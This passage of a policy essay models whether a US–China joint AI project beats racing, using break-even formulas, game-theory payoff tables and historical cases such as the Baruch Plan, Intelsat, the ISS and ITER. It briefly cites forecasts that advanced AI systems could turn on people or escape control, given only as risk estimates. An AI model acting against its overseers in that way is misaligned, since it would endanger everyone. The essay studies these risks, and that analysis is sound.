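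The third part is delay, and the loss from it depends on what the country does while it negotiates. A United States that paused its frontier work during the talks could lose its lead month by month if China carried on. One that kept working would lose mainly its officials' time. The United States keeps working in the commenters' version, so c may be well under 0.02. It could even be negative if unsuccessful talks still produced something useful, such as a way for the two countries to warn each other about accidents, and in that case the attempt would be worth making whatever the odds of success.

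A pause that both countries keep for some years and then abandon does more harm. Kokotajlo points out that the world's computing power would keep growing during the pause. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he says that the race might restart with ten or even a hundred times more computing power and would run correspondingly faster. The kill switches in the *AI 2040* plan are meant to guard against this.

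### A rival that responds

The commenters also complained that the model has no game theory. niplav treats the chance of agreement as a fixed number, but China's answer depends on what it would gain and what it expects the United States to do.

This affects how anyone should use the break-even formula, because some of the same inputs determine both the threshold and the odds of reaching it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost from the added risk. Neither country gains by being the first to accelerate if:

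shared cost > (increase in the chance of coming first) × (value of first place − value of second place)

If the inequality fails, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does. If it holds, they are in a trust dilemma, in which each is content to go slowly as long as it expects the other to, although mutual acceleration is also stable.

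niplav's values make a rough test possible. Say that accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. First place is worth 0.95 and second place 0.80, so the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. An American win in a race carries eight percentage points more extinction risk than the consortium, a cost of about 0.08. The risk outweighs the temptation, and cooperation could be stable. Now value second place at 0.3. The right-hand side becomes 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and the same two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

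So someone who dreads losing needs a higher chance of success and has less reason to expect it, at least if the rival dreads losing just as much. The two disagreements on this subject, over AI risk and over China, can't be settled separately and the answers multiplied together.

The probability of doom above which racing stops being the dominant choice depends on what happens if neither country builds superintelligence. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that nothing happens in that case and assigns it a value of zero. The threshold is then W ÷ (W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be. This gives 50% if W and D are equal, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good.

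In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume instead that a country that pauses can still win the race safely. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. Their formula implies that two equally capable countries, in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, would each pause if the other did, provided that catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. The first model requires a ratio of about 5.7 at the same risk.

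Most of the gap comes from the prospect of still winning something after a pause, and a joint project offers a more definite prospect of gain than a pause does. This supports the earlier idea that governments might accept limits as part of a joint project even if they would refuse those limits alone.

Racing is worth least under the break-even formula when rivals are nearly matched, but Roussel and colleagues find that this is also when the temptation to sprint is greatest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions under which states race although the expected result is negative for them. Making the catastrophe worse enlarges the region. In that model, the second mover controls nothing and a catastrophe caused by the other country is just as fatal, so a country that holds back gives up its chance of control and still faces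 much of the danger.

Shorter timelines probably also make agreement harder. In a version of the RAND model with repeated rounds, Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, provided that going slowly brings greater benefits in the meantime. If AGI were to arrive around 2028, there would be few such rounds.

### How safe the joint project would be

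niplav's 2% extinction risk for the consortium looks like the most generous number in the model. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves concede that centralising safety research could make it less efficient, and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the two countries carry out his own plan, which would give researchers about a decade.

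If the joint project carries a 15% risk, it is worth 0.85 instead of 0.98. If the United States races after a failure and c is 0.02, the probability of success needed to justify trying doubles to about 17%. With linked dates, it rises from 11% to 41%, because the project's value of 0.85 is only slightly higher than the 0.821 for racing.

That calculation isn't quite fair to Kokotajlo, because it combines his pessimism about cooperation with niplav's milder view of the race. Kokotajlo also thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. If the risk of racing is 50% and the risk of the joint project is 15%, the threshold is about 5%, whichever way the dates are drawn. The threshold depends mainly on how much risk the project removes. Someone who thinks both are equally risky has little reason to prefer the project, while someone who thinks time and care would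 help a great deal should be willing to try it even if success is very unlikely.

### Projects that form and are then betrayed

So far, an agreement has counted as success, which ignores the danger that either country might secretly run its own project. In a reply to critics, niplav sketched a more detailed model with four outcomes: both countries keep to the joint project, China secretly defects, the United States secretly defects, or they never agree and race instead.

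A simple way to include this is to add a chance of holding, the probability that a project, once running, stays at the frontier and is not secretly betrayed. Call it h. An agreement is then worth:

V_agreement = h × V_joint + (1 − h) × V_betrayed

Suppose that a betrayed project is worth 0.6 to the United States, slightly less than the 0.640 it gets from losing an open race, because it has lost time it would have spent competing while China has been building hurriedly and in secret. Then an agreement is better than racing only if h is above (0.754 − 0.6) ÷ (0.98 − 0.6), or about 41%. Below that, the project makes the United States worse off, and the expected loss grows as agreement becomes more likely. With linked dates, the minimum is about 58%.

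An agreement with a 70% chance of holding is worth 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.866. If failed talks lower the expected value by 0.02, the break-even probability of reaching agreement is 0.02 ÷ (0.866 − 0.754 + 0.02), or about 15%. In the linked version, it is 31%.

The 0.6 is another guess, and people disagree about whether it is too high or too low. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would gain by signing the *AI 2040* deal and running a covert project, even if that project failed, because the deal would slow the Americans down. That would make betrayal both likely and harmful.

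Another comment there described the plan as the United States giving up some of its lead in exchange for several years of safety research, knowing that China would cheat in small ways and eventually leave. If those years were used well, even a project that ended in betrayal might be better than an immediate race. Trying would then be justified however unlikely the agreement was to hold, since both outcomes would beat racing. Whether this is true depends largely on when the betrayal comes and how soon the other side finds out. If the project collapsed after six months, the United States would have lost part of its lead and nobody would have learned much.

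### The figures together

In the table, "new" marks figures that niplav didn't publish. They come from applying the formulas above to niplav's inputs, with changes where stated. "Separate" and "linked" refer to how the model draws the two countries' dates. In the linked version, China is a year behind.

| Calculation | Separate dates | Linked dates | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US wins a race | 53% | 84% | New |
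| Value of racing | 0.754 | 0.821 | niplav; linked figure new |
| Value of abstaining | 0.722 | 0.722 | niplav |
| Value of trying with a 10% chance, then abstaining | 0.748 | 0.748 | niplav |
| Value of trying with a 20% chance, then abstaining | 0.774 | 0.774 | niplav |
| Break-even if the US abstains after failure | 13% | 38% | New |
| Same, with Chinese-led futures worth 0.3 | 43% | 69% | New |
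| Break-even if the US races after failure, c = 0.02 | 8% | 11% | New |
| Same, with a 15% extinction risk in the joint project | 17% | 41% | New |
| Same, with a 2% extinction risk and a 70% chance of holding | 15% | 31% | New |
| Same, with a 15% extinction risk and a 70% chance of holding | 49% | Never worth trying | New |
| Minimum chance of holding, with a 2% extinction risk | 41% | 58% | New |

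The linked column deserves more weight because using separate dates is a factual mistake about how technology works. In that column, the threshold is low for a safe project that is sure to last, but it rises steeply as the project becomes less safe or less likely to last. When both happen, an agreement is worth 0.775, compared with 0.821 for racing.

The percentages in the rows with a 70% chance of holding refer to reaching an agreement. The chance of reaching one that also lasts is lower. With separate dates and a 2% extinction risk, for example, it is 0.15 × 0.7, or about 11%. An estimate of how often rivals set up joint projects should be compared with the 15%, and an estimate of how often such projects succeed from start to finish should be compared with the 11%.

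## What earlier joint projects between rivals show

One way to estimate the chance that such a project would succeed is to look at how often similar projects, called a reference class, have succeeded. If six out of twenty had worked, 30% would be a sensible first guess, before adjusting for whatever makes the new project different.

Joint projects between rival governments are rare, and how many of them worked depends heavily on what "worked" means. ITER, a fusion experiment under construction in France, counts as a success if the test is whether the United States and China both joined, but not yet if the test is whether it has produced any fusion. Anyone who chooses the test after looking at the cases can get almost any success rate.

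Earlier joint projects between rivals can be judged by four tests, each harder than the one before: whether the rivals signed an agreement, whether they built what they agreed to build, whether it delivered what they wanted roughly when they wanted it, and whether it survived a serious crisis between them. The first test is evidence about the chance of reaching an agreement, and the other three are evidence about the chance that a project holds together once it exists. A joint AI project would have to pass all four. Because it would also have to stay at the frontier, delivering late would be almost as bad as not delivering.

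### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the terms in a speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and inspect and license the rest. The authority would research atomic explosives itself, because it had to know more than any government to recognise a secret weapons programme. Goldstein and Salib want their joint lab to be the best in the world for a related reason, but Baruch would also have banned anyone else from doing the research.

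The plan had a weakness that a joint AI project would share. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants. So the plan would have put each host country closer to a bomb. An earlier American version, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, would have spread the plants among countries so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

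The two governments disagreed most about who would take the first risk. Baruch offered enough information to explain his proposals, but the United States would share more only after the treaty was ratified, and would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then walk away having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared it to a card game in which the Soviets had to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

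Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet Union replied with a proposal that reversed the order and was just as unacceptable to Washington. It required all atomic bombs to be destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect, left each country to punish its own violators, and kept the great powers' veto.

In December 1946, ten of the UN Atomic Energy Commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. *You need to know about the Baruch plan* traces the negotiations to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. The authority Baruch proposed was never created, and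 his speech did not estimate its cost.

Better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Andrei Gromyko, who delivered the Soviet reply, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up that bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had also lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet position moved a little in November, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies after the Americans had attacked the Soviet plan for leaving out inspection. But the Wilson Center warns against reading this as a sign that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

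American confidence also played a part. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Many officials expected the monopoly to last much longer, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared American and Soviet industry to a car and an oxcart. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. A government that overestimates its lead has less interest in sharing, so the same mistake about the American lead in AI could undermine a negotiation before it starts.

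Both atomic programmes continued unhindered during the talks, so this was a real example of the strategy of negotiating without leaving the race. The United States seems to have lost very little of its lead by trying, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to try again. Zaidi and Dafoe list other dangers, such as exposing a secret American effort to buy up the world's best uranium, or raising public hopes that the government would then disappoint. But the leaks known to have helped the Soviets came from outside the talks. Spies passed on secrets from the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a technical account that the US government had published itself.

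Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole failed episode as a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the outcome, and prefer to learn from how people behaved in it. They also list differences that make cooperation on AI harder or easier. AI is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and its strategic value has no obvious ceiling, whereas extra bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. But they judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other and had less directly opposed interests than the two sides did in 1946.

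The lesson about fairness seems to carry over best to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that a rival won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage.

### Intelsat

The AI proposals modelled on Intelsat have a good precedent for speed. President Kennedy announced a global satellite system in May 1961. The United States and its allies signed interim agreements in August 1964, launched a satellite in April 1965, and had coverage of every continent by 1969. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) rightly calls this proof of concept that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. But the Soviet Union did not join until 1991, so Intelsat mostly counts as a failure of cooperation between rivals.

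The satellite system's founding treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (printed by the UK Foreign Office, 1966), based contributions on an estimated cost of $200 million and required a special conference if the total was going to exceed $300 million. Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. Important decisions needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the United States had to win over some of its allies.

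The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972) puts the initial American share of the votes at 61%, which fits the treaty better than Forethought's figure of 60.1%. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, which would reduce the American share to 83% of its initial level. A initial share of 61% would fall to 50.6%, whereas 60.1% would fall to 49.9%, below the 50.5% that Forethought itself gives as the minimum.

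The Soviet Union could have joined in 1964. By the CIA's figures it would have had 0.5% of the votes, because shares were based largely on international telephone traffic and the Soviets had little of it. Moscow had once expected a different arrangement. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* records a meeting between American and Soviet officials in Geneva in June 1964. Anatoly Blagonravov, who led the Soviet side, said he had assumed since talks with NASA's Hugh Dryden in 1962 that joint efforts would lead to a global system. The Americans explained that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

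Instead of joining Intelsat, the Soviet Union organised a rival satellite network, Intersputnik. In 1972 it had nine members, all communist countries, while Intelsat had 83. Each Intersputnik member had one vote, unlike in Intelsat. But the Soviet Union owned all the rockets and satellites, so the CIA expected it to decide everything important. Equal votes in a joint AI project could likewise give one partner little say if the other supplied nearly all the chips.

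The United States held back a good deal even from friendly countries. Intelsat's members got free access to its inventions and technical data. But the 1967 revision of the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965) allowed the government to refuse satellites, launchers, engineering drawings, production methods and launch services to any country that would use them to undermine a single global system. The American armed forces also had their own satellite system, which selected allies could pay to use. Keeping military satellites separate made the commercial ones much easier to share, but a frontier AI model has no such separation between commercial and military uses.

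In 1985, when Intelsat had 109 member countries, its deputy director told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets could join whenever they liked (*The Soviets will not join Intelsat at the present*, 1985). They joined in 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist, according to the party list in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971). China had joined in 1977, when it had no communications satellites of its own. By then a permanent agreement had capped the American vote at 40%. In 2001 the members turned the business into a private company, leaving an intergovernmental body, ITSO, that now has 149 member states (ITSO, 2026).

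The Soviet Union, which had its own technology, refused a junior place for 27 years, while a rival without the technology accepted one after 13. China's position in AI today is much closer to the Soviet one. This counts against any plan in which the United States and its allies found the project and invite China later, although a large enough stake might persuade China to join. The Soviet Union did join Inmarsat, an organisation set up in 1979 to provide satellite services to ships, and became its second most active member.

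The United States and the Soviet Union also connected their systems without merging them. Under the revised hot-line agreement described by the CIA, the Soviets would build a ground station for Intelsat's satellites and the Americans would build one for the Soviet satellites, giving each government a second route to the other. The agreement was worded so that Moscow never had to deal formally with Intelsat. An AI incident channel needs about the same amount of cooperation.

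### The International Space Station

The International Space Station is the best example of rivals depending on each other, though the United States and Russia had almost stopped being rivals when it began. The existing partners invited Russia to join in 1993, two years after the Soviet collapse. The United States wanted Russian experience with long space missions and a way to discourage Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills elsewhere. Fifteen governments signed the agreement in January 1998, the first module was launched that November, and crews have lived aboard since November 2000. American spending alone had reached almost $75 billion by 2013, including shuttle flights.

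The partners in the International Space Station have shared little of what they know about building it. Under the 1998 agreement, each keeps legal control of the modules it supplies and can mark technical data as secret for commercial or export-control reasons. The partners mainly have to agree on how the parts connect and how to keep the crew alive, so NASA can dock with a Russian module without knowing how to make a Russian engine.

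Once the parts of the International Space Station were in orbit, neither side could easily leave, because the American segment generates most of the electricity and the Russian segment has provided most of the thrust that keeps the station from falling. This dependence caused delays early on. Russia ran short of money and launched its main living module in July 2000, more than two years late, which delayed everyone. From 2011 to 2020, the United States could not launch astronauts itself and had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft.

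Then Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, causing its worst crisis with the United States since the Cold War. Russian officials threatened to abandon the station, and in July the head of the Russian space agency said Russia would leave after 2024. But that same month the two countries' space agencies agreed to exchange seats on each other's spacecraft, and a Russian cosmonaut flew on an American capsule in October. In 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028.

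The space station is the only one of the five main cases that clearly passes all four tests with the rival as a member from the signing onward. A joint AI project might not hold together in the same way, because a country that left with a copy of the model could still use it, whereas half a space station is useless on its own. The split-key arrangement Bostrom describes could create some of the mutual dependence that is missing, as could data centres that neither country can run alone. The designers would have to build in that dependence deliberately, while on the station it came from the engineering.

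### ITER

ITER is meant to show that fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, can produce more heat than is needed to sustain it. The idea for the project came out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States left in the late 1990s and came back in 2003, the year China joined. The final agreement, signed in November 2006, has seven members: the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and each of the others about 9%.

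The members contribute mostly by supplying parts. American industry supplies the central magnet, for example, and a Chinese institute made one of the large ring-shaped magnets under a contract with the EU. This lets every country support its own industry and learn to make difficult components. All seven members also have the right to use the project's discoveries, while companies keep some protection for technology they already owned.

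Building ITER jointly has also been slow. In 2006 the members expected it to start up around 2016 and to cost about €5 billion to build. The schedule announced in 2024 has research starting in 2034 and fusion with the full fuel mixture in 2039, and cost estimates now exceed €20 billion. Nobody knows the exact total, because the members build components at home at their own prices. Some of the delay came from components that didn't match their specifications, and some was political, as when the US Congress refused nearly all of the American contribution for 2008.

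Still, the United States, China and Russia have all stayed in ITER since 2006, through the US–China trade war and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia shipped a large magnet to France for the project in late 2022, nine months after the invasion. This is evidence that a technical project can survive bad relations. But ITER's members could easily be patient, because nobody expected it to help win a war and no member had a fusion reactor at home that would make it obsolete within a year. An AI project that was 18 years late would be worthless, and even an 18-month delay might leave it without a purpose.

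### The US–China Clean Energy Research Center

The US–China Clean Energy Research Center is the only case in this section devoted to joint research between the United States and China. Presidents Obama and Hu announced it in November 2009, with at least $150 million over five years, half from each side. Teams of universities, government laboratories and companies worked on cleaner coal, electric vehicles and efficient buildings at sites in both countries rather than in a single laboratory. In 2014 the governments extended it for another five years, and they later added work on water and heavy trucks.

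The two sides dealt with the fear of stolen technology in advance. A technology management plan let participants keep ownership of whatever they brought in, and set out how they would divide the rights to anything they invented together. Companies could therefore join and still hold back anything they thought too valuable to risk.

The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the programme in 2016 and found that it had produced some results, but told officials to measure its performance better. A centre that mostly funds parallel projects is hard to judge, since much of the research might have happened without it. The second phase was due to end in 2020, by which time US–China relations had become far worse, and no third phase followed.

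The centre passes the first two tests and partly passes the third. It shows that American and Chinese institutions can agree on rules for intellectual property and work under them for about a decade. Both sides also lost little when it ended, because each could carry on with its half of the work. It is a decent model for shared research on AI safety.

### SESAME, and what Congress did about NASA

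Countries much more hostile to each other than the US and China have shared a laboratory. SESAME is a particle accelerator in Jordan that produces intense light for studying proteins, materials and archaeological objects. When it opened in 2017, its members included Israel, Iran, Egypt, Turkey, Pakistan, Cyprus, Jordan and the Palestinian Authority. It cost roughly $100 million, and Germany donated parts from an old machine in Berlin. In 2010, while it was being built, assassins killed two Iranian physicists who had been involved in it. Iran remained a member, although sanctions made it hard to pay its share.

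Israel and Iran could share the accelerator because it is a service rather than a joint weapon or product. Scientists bring their samples, take their measurements and go home. Governments can share a service without recognising each other, as they did with Intelsat. Israel and Iran were both members from 1973, and Kuwait ratified the treaty with a note that this didn't imply recognition of Israel.

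The United States and China haven't managed a joint project in space. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from using its funds to cooperate bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies, and it has repeated the ban in later spending laws. Exceptions require either specific permission from Congress or a certification that no sensitive technology will leak. NASA made such a certification in 2023 so that American researchers could apply to study Chinese moon samples. China was never a partner in the International Space Station, and it finished its own space station in 2022.

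The United States kept flying with Russia on the Space Station during the war in Ukraine, but it had already decided, in passing the ban, that ordinary space science with China was too risky. Willingness to cooperate with one rival is therefore weak evidence of willingness to cooperate with another, even within the same agency.

### The cases compared

"Separability" in the table means how far each member can do its part without revealing how it does it.

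| Project | Rivalry when founded | Military value | Commercial value | Separability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | US and Soviet Union, getting worse | Very high | Unclear at the time | Low | Never adopted |
| Intelsat | US and Soviet Union, with the Soviets outside | Moderate; armed forces had their own systems | High | High | Delivered quickly, but the Soviets joined only in 1991 |
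| Space Station | US and Russia, unusually friendly | Low | Low | High in construction, low in operation | Delivered and survived 2022 |
| ITER | US, China and Russia, fairly mild | Low | Possibly huge, but decades away | High | Members stayed; about 18 years late |
| Clean Energy Research Center | US and China, fairly mild | Low | Moderate | Very high | Some results; lapsed after two phases |
| SESAME | Israel and Iran, severe | Low | Low | Very high | Opened in 2017 |

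A joint AI project would have very high military and commercial value and, if the partners really share one model, low separability. Only the Baruch Plan comes close to that combination, and it was never carried out. SESAME worked between countries that were close to war, so hostility alone doesn't prevent cooperation when a project offers little worth stealing and no advantage over the other side to gain.

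### Has any pair of rivals built a decisive technology together?

None of these cases is a true precedent for a joint US–China AI project. Even the Baruch Plan is an imperfect match, because Stalin seems to have feared the bomb less than the Americans did, and he thought larger conventional forces could partly offset it. He still wanted one badly enough to start a crash programme.

The Manhattan Project was a joint project between allies. Britain contributed its expertise and joined as a junior partner during the war. In August 1946 the United States passed a law that cut off the exchange of atomic secrets even with Britain, which restarted its own programme and tested a bomb in 1952. The United States never let the Soviet Union into the project, although the two were allies in the same war.

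Germany and Russia fought each other in the First World War and again from 1941, but between the wars Germany and the Soviet Union secretly ran military schools and test sites together. They worked on aircraft, tanks and poison gas on Soviet territory until 1933. Both were outcasts that feared other countries more than each other, and Germany needed somewhere to hide work that the peace treaty prohibited. The United States and China have no third power to unite against, unless both governments come to see uncontrolled AI as a similar threat.

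In 1986 Reagan offered to share his planned missile shield with the Soviet Union once it existed. Gorbachev didn't believe him, and pointed out that the United States wouldn't even sell his country milking machines. China's government would doubt an American offer to share frontier AI for much the same reason, since it can't freely buy American chips.

No recorded attempt by rivals to share a decisive technology has succeeded, but there have been very few attempts. If each serious attempt had a 20% chance of success, two attempts would both fail 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). This history should rule out optimism about reaching an agreement, but we can't use it to tell a 20% chance from a 2% one.

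### What the record leaves out

The evidence above covers only projects that people remember. A proposal abandoned during discussions usually leaves no organisation, budget or official evaluation, so it rarely appears on lists of joint projects, which therefore consist mostly of proposals that did well.

The cases above show how many proposals for joint projects are largely forgotten. The Baruch Plan is listed as one case, but Zaidi and Dafoe describe seven successive proposals between 1944 and 1946, and most people have heard of only one. The joint satellite system that Blagonravov thought he was discussing in 1962 is documented mainly in diplomatic records, while Intelsat has been studied at length. In September 1963 Kennedy suggested at the United Nations that Americans and Soviets go to the moon together. Within months he had died and Congress had forbidden NASA to spend money on a joint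 landing without congressional consent.

The share of cases in which rivals signed up as partners depends heavily on which cases are counted. By a rough count, they did so in three of the five main cases (the Space Station, ITER and the clean energy centre), or 60%. Adding the 1962 satellite idea, the 1963 moon proposal and Reagan's missile shield makes it three out of eight, or 38%. Counting the seven atomic proposals separately makes it three out of fourteen, or 21%. None of these percentages is the right one. The 21% figure counts one failure too many times, because the seven atomic proposals weren't independent attempts and several never reached the Soviets. But the missing cases are nearly all failures, so finding more of them would usually lower the rate.

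The bias is weaker for the later tests. Once governments have signed a treaty and started paying for a project, its collapse is usually documented, so the record is better evidence about whether a project lasts than about whether rivals will agree to one. But people studying cooperation still tend to pick the Space Station because it survived. And the projects that lasted were ones in which neither partner could have gained much by betraying the other.

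## Whether each side would join, comply and detect cheating

The US and China would be far more tempted to cheat on a joint AI project than the partners in ITER or the International Space Station have been. The project's survival would depend on whether each government still preferred to keep its promises, and on whether the other would notice in time if it broke them.

### Two kinds of race

People who think cooperation is hopeless usually treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present that view with the payoffs below, then argue against it. Each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The numbers show only how each country ranks the outcomes.

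| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives the United States a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the race is really a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with different payoffs:

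| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the United States does best by matching whatever China does.

Restraint is better for the United States if the chance that China also holds back, q, is above 1/9, or about 11%, because restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever q is. Katzke and Futerman don't give the 11% figure, but they make the general point that the worse a race is compared with cooperation, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will hold back, so inspections can be far from perfect.

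In a joint project, holding back means keeping to the shared work and its limits. If the two governments face a trust dilemma, both already want to comply, and inspectors mainly have to reassure them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each is tempted to cheat, so inspectors must catch cheating often enough, and the penalty must be severe enough, that cheating isn't worthwhile.

### The case against racing

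Katzke and Futerman assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

On those premises, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before it lost the race. The United States could escape this danger in three ways, but none helps much. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no need to race it. The United States might hide the project, but something so large is hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race is too close for anyone to spend time on safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because if China can't keep up by stealing American research, attacking becomes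 more attractive.

If the premises are true, the AI would also be harder to control. To beat every army and every rival AI at once, a system would have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it. The few people in charge of such a system would also have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, and could use it to end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

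This argument is strongest against someone who firmly holds both premises. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage can reject much of it, but also has less reason to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum develop that second idea by changing two numbers in the prisoner's dilemma. They cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing is dangerous. Several of the dangers would remain even if researchers learned to make AI do what its operators want. For example, operators could misuse it, or a frightened rival could start a war.

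They also cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring lasting dominance. Perhaps no single step in AI is decisive, so a country at "level 30" could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A country that fell behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If AI suddenly improved fast enough to open a huge gap, the winner might be unable to control what it had built.

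Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still couldn't impose its will on them. Those wars are good evidence that governing a hostile country is hard, but weaker evidence about what a country could do with AI that can disable a rival's nuclear weapons, which is what each government would fear most.

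With both changes, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking they are right, but on these payoffs racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival would hold back would race.

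The argument therefore needs a further assumption, such as that working together brings extra benefits. If these raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, the result would be a trust dilemma, in which each country should hold back if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to do the same. A joint project is meant to provide such benefits. The payoff for the country left behind might also be higher than 0, since losing is less bad if winning doesn't bring dominance.

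Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself, and less likely by offering to cooperate. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

### A rival that sees the danger differently

Mateusz notes that racing advocates commonly claim the rival would race whatever happens. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on their assumption that both governments understand the risk. If Washington has the payoffs in the second table and Beijing has those in the first, Beijing races regardless, so Washington's best reply is to race too. A trust dilemma requires both governments to be worried enough about the risk, and each to know that the other is.

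Roussel and colleagues describe a version of this, which they call "Subversion", in which the leading country pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the follower worries less, or is more desperate, and takes the chance to overtake it. They also report an argument by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a pause would give China an enormous advantage. The institute cited a plan for superintelligence announced by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba and backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

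That plan is evidence of what one Chinese company wants while there is no agreement, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would refuse one. Still, the racers don't have to prove that Beijing would refuse, because reasonable doubt is enough to make a cautious government hesitate.

Roussel and colleagues think that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which should make restraint more attractive. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But this polling doesn't show what Chinese leaders believe, and each side may suspect the other of exaggerating its worries to slow its rival down.

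Even a government that takes the danger of superintelligence seriously may race to build it. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally disastrous, so it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it lowered the chance of China building one to below 10%.

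### Whether a close race makes a deal easier

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish may sensibly race an opponent who has all ten miles to go, but two runners who start level should call off the race if they can. When two countries are close in AI, both must take seriously the chance of losing, and a country that dislikes that gamble should prefer a truce.

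Goldstein and Salib accept that the same analogy supports the opposite advice for a clear leader. They also accept that the AI race may have "momentum", meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the last. If AI that is 5% better brings 5% more of the world's wealth, AI that is 10% better might bring 20% more. If so, a country already ahead should press on. But two nearly level countries gain little from each step, and each can match the other's spending.

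Recent estimates suggest that the United States leads China by about six months, give or take two, though none is a precise measurement. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a range of four to eight months, taken from the AI Futures Project, as an input to a scenario. The July 2026 critique mentioned earlier put the lead at perhaps eight months.

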